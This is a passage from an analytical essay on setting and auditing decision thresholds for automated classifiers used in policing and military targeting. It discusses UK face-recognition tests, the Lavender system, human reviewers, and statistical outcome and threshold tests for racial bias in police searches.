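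The experiments probably make people look more independent than they would be at work, for two reasons. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a police officer checking a face match starts from the machine's suggestion. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen many correct flags in a row may therefore accept the next one without checking it properly.

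People can also adjust too little in response to an automated aid. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which operators shifted their criterion toward an aid's verdict by less than they should have. The police officers who underreacted to dispatchers' warnings did much the same. These results are compatible with automation bias if people adjust by a moderate amount regardless of the aid's quality. That amount would be too small for a good aid and too large for one that is right half the time.

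### Checks on police face searches

In a British face search, an operator and then an investigating officer check the algorithm's match. Because the operator compares the same two faces as the algorithm, the same lookalike may well mislead both. The officer can gather evidence independent of the image, such as where the person was on the day in question or whether a witness recognizes them, so most of the protection for an innocent person has to come from this second stage.

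In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services found weaknesses in the second stage. Besides the investigators who didn't know that search results were only intelligence, the inspectors found some who did not always do enough to corroborate a match before acting on it, Bot Mutiny reports. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The Home Office's assurance that nobody acts on a match alone therefore describes a rule that officers did not always follow, although the inspectors did not suggest that such cases were common.

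The inspectors also found that some users had submitted blurred pictures or images showing several faces, which makes the software's matches less reliable and gives the operator less to compare. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, British police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 590 searches a day with results to check. To work out how much the checks add, a force would need to know what share of the wrong matches its operators and investigators rejected. That is hard to establish because, according to CaraComp, the police do not always log their searches.

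New York police ran about a third of some 26,000 face searches without a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). If the careful reviewer did not see a third of the 1,000 flags in the example, precision would fall from 51% to 21%. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that in August 2026 Britain's data protection regulator found weaker compliance in searches of recorded images than in live face recognition.

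### Twenty seconds per name

One of the officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. That check uses evidence from outside the rating, but it can't distinguish a male militant from a male civilian. If 90% of the people on the list were militants and a tenth of the rest were women, rejecting those women would raise precision only to 91%.

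At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours to check. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 officers could complete in 30 days of eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes might not be enough to judge whether somebody is a militant, but an army choosing which people to bomb in their homes could have managed a more serious check.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Relying on a Washington Post investigation, they say its use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Both accounts could be true, since commanders who accept lower confidence may also allow less time for checking. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders who set the standard decided to accept more errors, and the individual reviewer matters less.

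### Does a human in the loop justify a looser threshold?

The claim is correct in principle. Let p be the probability that a borderline case is a target, H the share of true flags that the reviewer keeps, and F the share of false flags that the reviewer approves. Flagging the case prevents a miss with probability p × H and causes a false positive with probability (1 − p) × F. If review costs nothing, the machine should flag the case when

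p / (1 − p) > (C_FP / C_FN) × (F / H)

Without a reviewer, F and H are both 1, and this becomes the ordinary cost-ratio rule. The table applies it to a case where a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss.

| Reviewer | False flags approved (F) | True flags kept (H) | Best machine threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Careful | 10% | 95% | 49% |
| Errors half correlated with the machine's | 58% | 94% | 85% |
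| Lax | 90% | 100% | 89% |

A careful reviewer justifies a much looser threshold. In the district with 200 armed men and 39,600 unarmed ones, the machine's best threshold falls from about 4.7 to 3.6 on the score scale. The system then strikes about ten armed men instead of fewer than one, while the expected number of unarmed men struck stays below one. The threshold of 2 that produced the 1,000 flags is still far too low. With the lax reviewer, the best threshold barely changes. The 85% figure is generous, because a false flag that scores high enough to reach that threshold will look even more like an armed man to somebody who sees the same image.

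The formula holds only if F and H stay the same after the threshold drops. Reviewers need enough time for the extra flags, and the force has to measure their rejection rates at the new volume. Reviewers need evidence that the machine didn't use, and they must be free to reject flags, which is doubtful where superiors are demanding more targets. The formula also counts a rejected false flag as harmless. That is nearly true when an operator dismisses a face match in a minute, but less true when armed officers have already stopped the person, as they did Taki Allen.

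A face search can meet these conditions if investigators corroborate every match, so its low threshold is justified only if the problems the inspectors found are fixed. A 20-second check of a target's sex does not meet them, because the reviewer has too little evidence and too little time. Since Lavender's targets got only that check, its threshold should have been about as strict as that of a weapon that fires without human approval.

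## How an audit can expose a biased threshold

A force that wants to defend a loose threshold has to measure how many false flags its reviewers reject. Similar measurements can show whether the threshold treats groups unequally, but what an auditor can measure depends on access. With the classifier's scores and the ground truth, an auditor can calculate nearly everything that matters. An auditor who can only submit pictures and read the answers can still test the classifier on a version of the shooter task. An auditor with only records of whom officers searched and what they found must infer the threshold from those results, and the most popular method can identify the wrong group as the one treated unfairly.

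### With scores and ground truth

With full access, the auditor works in four steps.

1. Gather cases from each group for which somebody has already established the ground truth.
2. Run them through the classifier and save every score.
3. At each of several thresholds, work out the hit rate and the false positive rate for each group.
4. Convert each pair of rates into d′ and c.

As with human shooters, the remedy is a better classifier if d′ is lower for one group, and a different threshold if only c is lower. Checking several thresholds matters because a system may look fair only at the one its maker prefers.

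Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested live face recognition in roughly this way. Cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to a match. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the laboratory sent volunteers past the cameras during five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Each volunteer walked through about ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on their badge to log each pass. The testers later replayed the video against a watchlist that included the volunteers, to measure hits, and against one that left them out, to measure false positives. They added about 178,000 custody photographs to the lists, although the Metropolitan Police had never used a list as long as 10,000. The longer lists produced errors that would normally be too rare to count.

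The software was NeoFace, from the Japanese company NEC. At a threshold of 0.64, it made no false matches in about 4,000 passes, and its hit rate was 79%. At 0.56, the hit rate was 94% and the false positive rate was 1.15%. Of the 33 volunteers with a false match at that setting, 22 were Black, though Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. The default of 0.60 produced ten false matches, too few to establish any difference between groups.

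The software's standards for which faces were clear enough to compare also affected the results. When the testers relaxed them, the hit rate at a match threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%, and false matches rose from ten to twelve. An auditor who recorded only the match threshold would have missed the change.

In March 2026 the laboratory replayed the same video through software from another company, Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the error rates below. The d′ values are calculated from those rates, and d′ is undefined where the measured false positive rate is zero.

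| Threshold | Hits, Black | Hits, white | False positives, Black | False positives, white | d′, Black | d′, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 94% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 45 | 96% | 92% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 93% | 90% | 1.7% | 0% | 3.6 | none |
| 55 | 91% | 88% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.9 | none |

At a threshold of 40, c is −0.2 for Black volunteers and 0.6 for white ones. The software therefore reported matches more readily for Black passers-by, and it was also worse at telling their real matches from false ones. The gap in hits is less certain than the gap in false positives, because more Black volunteers came on July 28, when the cameras worked best.

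The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55. It counts a difference between groups against a system only if the difference is statistically significant and has consequences for the people affected, such as more than one false alert per 1,000 passes for one group. Only seven false alerts remained at 55. Judging from the group averages, one Black woman caused five of them, and an Asian man and a Black man caused one each. The laboratory acknowledges that seven alerts are too few to reveal a difference.

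"Equitable" is therefore a weak verdict. The fewer people the testers recruit, the harder it is to find a significant difference and the easier it is for the system to meet the standard. For a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory's scaling method gives Black women a rate of about one false alert in 1,200 passes at a threshold of 55. That estimate is just inside the limit, but its standard error is as large as the estimate itself.

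The laboratory found that raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false positive rate. If that holds within each group, the Black volunteers' rate was about 23 times the white volunteers' rate at a threshold of 40 and is still about 23 times as high at 55, where errors are too rare to show up among 400 people. A police force could still defend 55, because a passer-by may reasonably care more about the size of the risk than about the ratio. But its defence would have to be that the inequality is small, since the test hasn't shown that there is none.

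### How many clean trials are enough

If a classifier's actual false positive rate is p, the chance that it makes no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a false positive, an auditor can be 95% confident that the actual rate is below 3/n.

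The earlier figure of 30,000 error-free trials to rule out an error rate above 0.01% comes from this rule. An audit needs that many for each group, because error-free results for white men don't show that the rate is low for Black women. A single error in a group raises the number needed for that group to about 47,000.

The trials also have to be independent. NeoFace produced no false positives in 4,000 passes at a threshold of 0.64, which seems to put its false positive rate below 0.075%. But about 400 people made those passes, and somebody who resembles a face on the list may trigger a false match every time. If each person always produced the same result, the effective sample would be 400 and the limit would be 0.75%.

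The Corsight results show that repeated passes by the same people give less information than the same number of passes by different people. At a threshold of 45, Black women had a false positive rate of 5% over some 600 passes. If those passes had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.9 percentage points. The laboratory, which averaged each woman's passes before comparing people, reports 2.0. The 600 passes therefore held about as much information as 120 independent ones. Even with no false positives, 600 such passes would rule out only rates above about 2.5%. Treating the passes as independent would wrongly lower that limit to 0.5%.

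Comparing two groups also takes large samples. Suppose the actual false positive rate is 0.1% in one group and 0.2% in another. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 23,500 independent trials in each group.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. NIST could run so large a test because government agencies already held the photographs with identities attached. An army testing a weapon detector would have to film tens of thousands of people in each group and verify that they were unarmed, which is laborious, although unarmed people are easy to find.

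### The shooter task for machines

An auditor without access to the scores can make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as skin tone, clothing or setting, and see whether the system's decision changes. Suppose 1,000 pairs show the same man holding the same phone, once with light skin and once with dark skin, and the decision changes in 40 pairs. If the system classified only the dark-skinned man as armed in 30 of those pairs and only the light-skinned man in the other 10, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one in 450 such tests. If the split were 20 to 20, the system would be unstable but would favor neither group.

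Because the auditor made the pictures, they also know the ground truth. Pairs with a phone give a false positive rate for each group, and pairs with a gun give a hit rate. The auditor can then calculate d′ and c from these rates, as for human players.

An auditor can find where the decision flips by testing images in which different amounts of the gun are hidden. Suppose the system calls a light-skinned man armed once half of his rifle shows from under his coat, but calls a dark-skinned man armed once a third of it shows. The difference measures how much less evidence the system needs to call the dark-skinned man armed, and the auditor can find it without seeing the system's scores.

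No published study seems to have given the shooter task to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The closest experiments vary people's appearance but test something other than gun recognition. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, tested software that names what a person in a video is doing. They animated 200 movements covering 20 actions and rendered each in seven skin tones, keeping the body, clothes, background and camera the same. In one case, a model correctly labeled a light-skinned figure as cartwheeling but labeled a darker-skinned figure making the same movement as doing capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art.

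All three models that could follow the videos changed some answers when the skin tone changed, and the most accurate model changed the most. The researchers then tested whether some pairs of skin tones caused more changes than others. Seven tones make 21 pairs, so a few will look significant by chance, and nearly all the significant differences disappeared after the researchers corrected for this. They suggest that the models may react to appearance in general without singling out a group, or that the animations were not realistic enough to reveal a pattern. Their measure also counts changed answers without recording the direction of each change, which is what matters most for a weapon detector.

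Other researchers have found associations with violence. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) tested how strongly a model linked the word "terrorist" to images of people from four racial groups. An even split would have been 25% each, but the paper reports 39% for Black people and 12% for white people. Correcting the model's output changed these figures to 29% and 25%. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models on an ambiguous scene of a person who might be about to play baseball or commit violence. One model's characteristic words for the Black man included "gang" and "handgun", but its words for the white man included "violence" and "crime".

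The wording of the question in a bias test can change what the test measures. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited only the face in real photographs and asked which version of the person a model would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. It told the model to approximate how people in society judge others, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. An unbiased model that knew the stereotypes well could look biased by following that instruction. An auditor of a targeting system should give it the exact input and instructions it receives in use.

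#### Put the test cases near the threshold

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models paired transcripts of emergency calls and asked them to assign each call one of five priority levels. The transcripts in each pair were identical except for one detail, such as whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. Across 19,800 answers, the detail changed the priority mainly when the seriousness of the incident was unclear. References to Muslim dress or names had the largest effect and references to race the smallest. In several scenarios, the detail lowered the priority.

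An audit needs ambiguous cases to expose a biased threshold. A man openly aiming a rifle scores far above any sensible threshold whatever his skin tone, so a thousand such pictures would make a biased system look fair. The experiment has two weaknesses that an auditor can avoid. The researchers compared calls that mentioned "a Black man" with calls that gave no description, so they can't separate the effect of race from the effect of a more detailed report. Adding a version with "a white man" would have let them do so. They also ran each version 30 times with the models' randomness turned off, varying only the caller's opening and closing phrases. Like the volunteers' repeated walks past a camera, those runs provide far less evidence than 30 separate calls would.

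A paired test can miss a bias that works through something the auditor didn't vary. A system that ignores skin tone but raises the score of everyone in a mostly Black district would pass a skin-tone test, so the audit also needs pairs that differ only in setting. A gap between groups may not be the main fault, however. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested language models in simulated military planning. Every model chose some civilian targets, but signs of bias between regions were rarely significant, and the choice of model mattered more than anything else.

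### The outcome test and why it misleads

Auditors of human decisions usually have no scores and can't run experiments. For police searches, they have records of whom officers searched and what they found. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test for such cases in 1957, using bank loans as his example. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank is probably holding minority borrowers to a higher standard. Applied to police, the test compares the share of searches that find contraband across racial groups. Police researchers call this share the "hit rate", which is the same as precision. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

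*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example where this reasoning fails. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance. The officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test indicates bias against Black drivers even though the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

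The test can also indicate bias against the wrong group. In another of their examples, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and find contraband on 39% of those searched, and they search 64% of "blue" drivers and find it on 44%. Those figures fit a threshold of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue ones, which is bias against red drivers. If guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart, the figures fit equally well with 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue ones, which is bias against blue drivers.

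Precision averages over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold, but only the people who barely qualified for a search show where the threshold is. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes identifying these marginal drivers as the main difficulty for tests of this kind, because ordinary police records don't show who they were.

### The threshold test

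Simoiu and her colleagues devised the threshold test to estimate the thresholds themselves. It assumes that each traffic stop works as follows.

1. The officer forms a probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. Across all stops, p follows a curve between 0 and 1 that has its own average and spread for each racial group in each police department.
2. The officer searches the driver if p reaches the department's threshold for that group.
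3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

For each group in each department, the auditor sees two numbers, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that succeeded. The model has three unknowns for each: the average, the spread and the threshold. With 100 departments and four groups, that makes 800 observations and 1,200 unknowns, so the data fit many different answers equally well. The researchers cut the unknowns to 606 by assuming that a group's average in a department combines one effect of the group with one effect of the department, and likewise for the spread. They then used a Bayesian method, starting with loose guesses about every unknown and revising them to fit the data.

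They applied the test to 4.5 million stops between 2009 and 2014 by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14% to 16% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11% to 16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3% to 10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5% to 8% |

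Under the cost-ratio rule, the 15% threshold for white drivers implies that missing contraband is 5.7 times as bad as a fruitless search, and the 7% threshold for Black drivers implies that it is 13 times as bad. If the estimates are right, officers were acting as though a fruitless search of a Black driver was less than half as serious as one of a white driver. The outcome test alone shows only a narrow gap, with officers finding contraband in 29% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers.

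In Raleigh the two tests give opposite results. Officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers. The outcome test therefore indicates bias against white drivers. The threshold test indicates bias against Black drivers, because it estimates that officers searched them when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the results differ because more of the stopped Black drivers had contraband in plain view, which raised the success rate of searches without officers applying a higher standard to them. They say it is difficult to know for sure which test is right.

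The researchers also tested whether their result held up. The gap persisted when they analyzed the data separately by year, time of day, age and gender. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the test found almost no "discrimination", as it should. When they counted only searches that required probable cause, the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The gap remained, but the size of the increase shows how much the thresholds depend on which searches an auditor includes.

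Some innocent explanations remain. Officers may accept weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious offense, and the records don't include the suspected offense. Departments may also search more readily in heavily policed neighborhoods, where a search takes less time. If either pattern correlates with race, the test will falsely indicate discrimination by officers.

#### Critics and rivals

One of the test's inventors has since criticized it. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) object that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. Their alternative uses no such model and indicates discrimination only when officers search one group more often than another and find contraband on its members less often.

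If officers held both groups to the same threshold, the group with more contraband would be searched more often, and those searches would also succeed more often. Searching a group more often but with less success therefore suggests a lower threshold for that group. In North Carolina, this rule indicates discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers, but it is inconclusive for Asian drivers and for Black drivers in Raleigh. Gaebler and Goel applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

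The proof requires that, as the risk level rises, one group's share of the people at that level either only rises or only falls. This roughly holds when members of both groups are equally hard to judge, and Gaebler and Goel found it approximately true in data on loans, law students, defendants and police stops. It fails for the red and blue drivers, where an auditor using their rule would also accuse officers of the wrong bias. It is also doubtful for recognition software, because d′ was 3.4 for Black faces and 4.3 for white faces at the same setting.

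Auditors can also compare police stops made in daylight with stops made after dark. Officers can't easily see a person's race at night, so a racial gap in stops that shrinks after sunset suggests that race was affecting decisions. Researchers usually restrict the comparison to hours that are light in some seasons and dark in others. In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) noticed that running a threshold test separately on day and night stops gives two different estimates of how likely each group is to carry contraband, even though people's habits don't change at sunset. Their version forces the estimates to be the same and requires the threshold to be no higher at night than by day. On New York stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2012, it revealed disparities that the standard test had missed.

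Yuan and Ye's simulations are less persuasive. The standard test recovered the true thresholds more accurately, which they attribute to overfitting. Their own test identified more of the biased precincts, but they generated the artificial data under the same two assumptions built into it, which gave it an advantage. It is also questionable whether officers lower their threshold after dark.

A different design compares several stops of the same driver. Officers sometimes record one person as Hispanic in one stop and white in another, and *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) tests whether officers search that person more often when they perceive them as Hispanic. This controls for differences between drivers but not between officers. If Hispanic officers are both more likely to see a driver as Hispanic and more likely to search, the test will show a gap even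 if no individual officer is biased.

### Missing outcomes in war

Police learn what every search finds, but after an airstrike there may be nobody left to ask, and the force that fired usually writes the record. Suppose that 90% of the people struck in one group were really fighters and only 60% in another. If the force records the first group correctly but records four in five of the second group's dead civilians as fighters, its records will show a precision of 90% for the first group and 92% for the second. The outcome test would then suggest that the force had been slightly stricter with the second group, when it was actually killing them on weaker evidence. Teams who label the dead should therefore work without knowing the scores. Where the definition of a fighter is in dispute, as it was with Hamas's civilian employees, the auditor should calculate the error rates under each definition.

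Misses are harder to count, because a fighter whom the classifier didn't flag leaves no record. Without that count, an auditor can't calculate the hit rate or d′. The auditor could ask analysts to investigate a random sample of unflagged people, but if one man in a hundred is armed and the running example's threshold is 2, a sample of 1,000 unflagged men would contain only about five armed ones. A sample of 1,000 men who scored between 1 and 2 would contain about 25. The auditor can combine that group with smaller samples from lower scores, weighting each group's results by its share of the population. A drawback is that analysts would have to watch people who have done nothing to attract attention.

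Conditions also change faster in a war than testers can work. During the Cardiff deployment in 2022, extreme heat broke the police cameras, and the hurried replacement recognized noticeably fewer faces until the testers adjusted its settings, Mansfield reports. In the Corsight test, the hit rate ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments, a slightly wider spread than between any of the demographic groups. A test result applies only to the software version, camera type and kind of place tested, so an army that moves from a city to farmland needs a new test.

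Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to an audit than armies suggest. An inspector with clearance could bring sealed test images to a base, have staff run them through the system, and leave with only the system's decisions. The army would not have to reveal its model or its threshold. The inspector would have to keep the images secret until the test and check that the tested version was the one used in the field, since staff could otherwise prepare a copy that performs better on the test.

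Police deployments filmed an estimated 132,000 passers-by alongside the volunteers, but the testers discarded matches for the passers-by because they had no ground truth on their identities. An auditor can still use such a crowd to measure how often the system raises alerts in ordinary conditions, and whether that rate jumps after a settings change.

### What a threshold log should contain

Much of this work becomes easier if the system keeps a log. For each case, it should store the score, the version of the software, the threshold then in force, what the reviewer decided, and any ground truth that emerged later, with the name of whoever established it. For each change of threshold, it should store:

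- the time, and the old and new settings
- the person who ordered the change and the person who approved it
- the reason
- the cost ratio that the commander considers right
- the base rate that the commander assumed

An auditor can check a threshold's log entry for consistency without investigating any deaths. Suppose a commander considers killing an unarmed man 9 times as bad as missing an armed one, assumes that half the men in the area are armed, and sets the threshold at 2.1, which is correct for a classifier with a d′ of 2. If someone later lowers the threshold to 1.4 without changing the stated ratio of 9 to 1, the entry is inconsistent, because the new threshold implies a ratio of only 2.2 to 1. If a survey then shows that one man in ten is armed, a threshold of 1.4 implies that the force treats killing an unarmed man as about a quarter as bad as missing an armed one.

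Logged scores also identify the marginal cases, which solves the problem that defeats the outcome test. The auditor can compare the groups using only the people who scored just above the threshold. If 60% of them were real targets in one group and 30% in another, the same score reflected much stronger evidence in the first group than in the second. A hundred verified cases from each group would be enough to detect a gap that wide. Police officers cannot supply an equivalent record of the drivers they only just decided to search, so a machine is easier to audit than a person in this respect.

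Officers can falsify the reasons they log for changing a threshold. An officer who knows that inspectors look for "not enough targets" may write something else. The times and settings are harder to disguise if the software records them automatically, and an inspector can compare them with the number of people flagged each day.

### Error tests and audits of procedure

Most official audits check whether an organization has rules, whether staff follow them and who is responsible, rather than whether a threshold is biased. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited five police forces' use of face recognition and made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part. The article's title indicates that the regulator wanted clear senior oversight of the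 staff who use the technology.

An inspector can audit a force's policies and interview its staff even when the system isn't running. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* notes that Essex Police's list of deployments ended with a 77th on August 26, and that deployments had paused by the time the regulator carried out its audit in November. But such an audit doesn't measure false positives, and a force could adopt every recommendation while running Corsight's software at a threshold of 40, where the laboratory's test found a false positive rate of 10% for Black women and 0.2% for white women.

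Error tests, by contrast, leave out what people do with the software. The National Physical Laboratory did not examine what operators do after an alert, so its results can't show whether officers dismiss false matches or stop the people matched. A software test also can't detect a decision to use a worse setting. When British police chiefs raised the threshold for custody-photograph searches in 2024 and reversed the increase a month later, the software's error rates at each threshold stayed the same. An inspector would have had to ask who changed the setting, on what evidence, and how many innocent people they expected it to affect.
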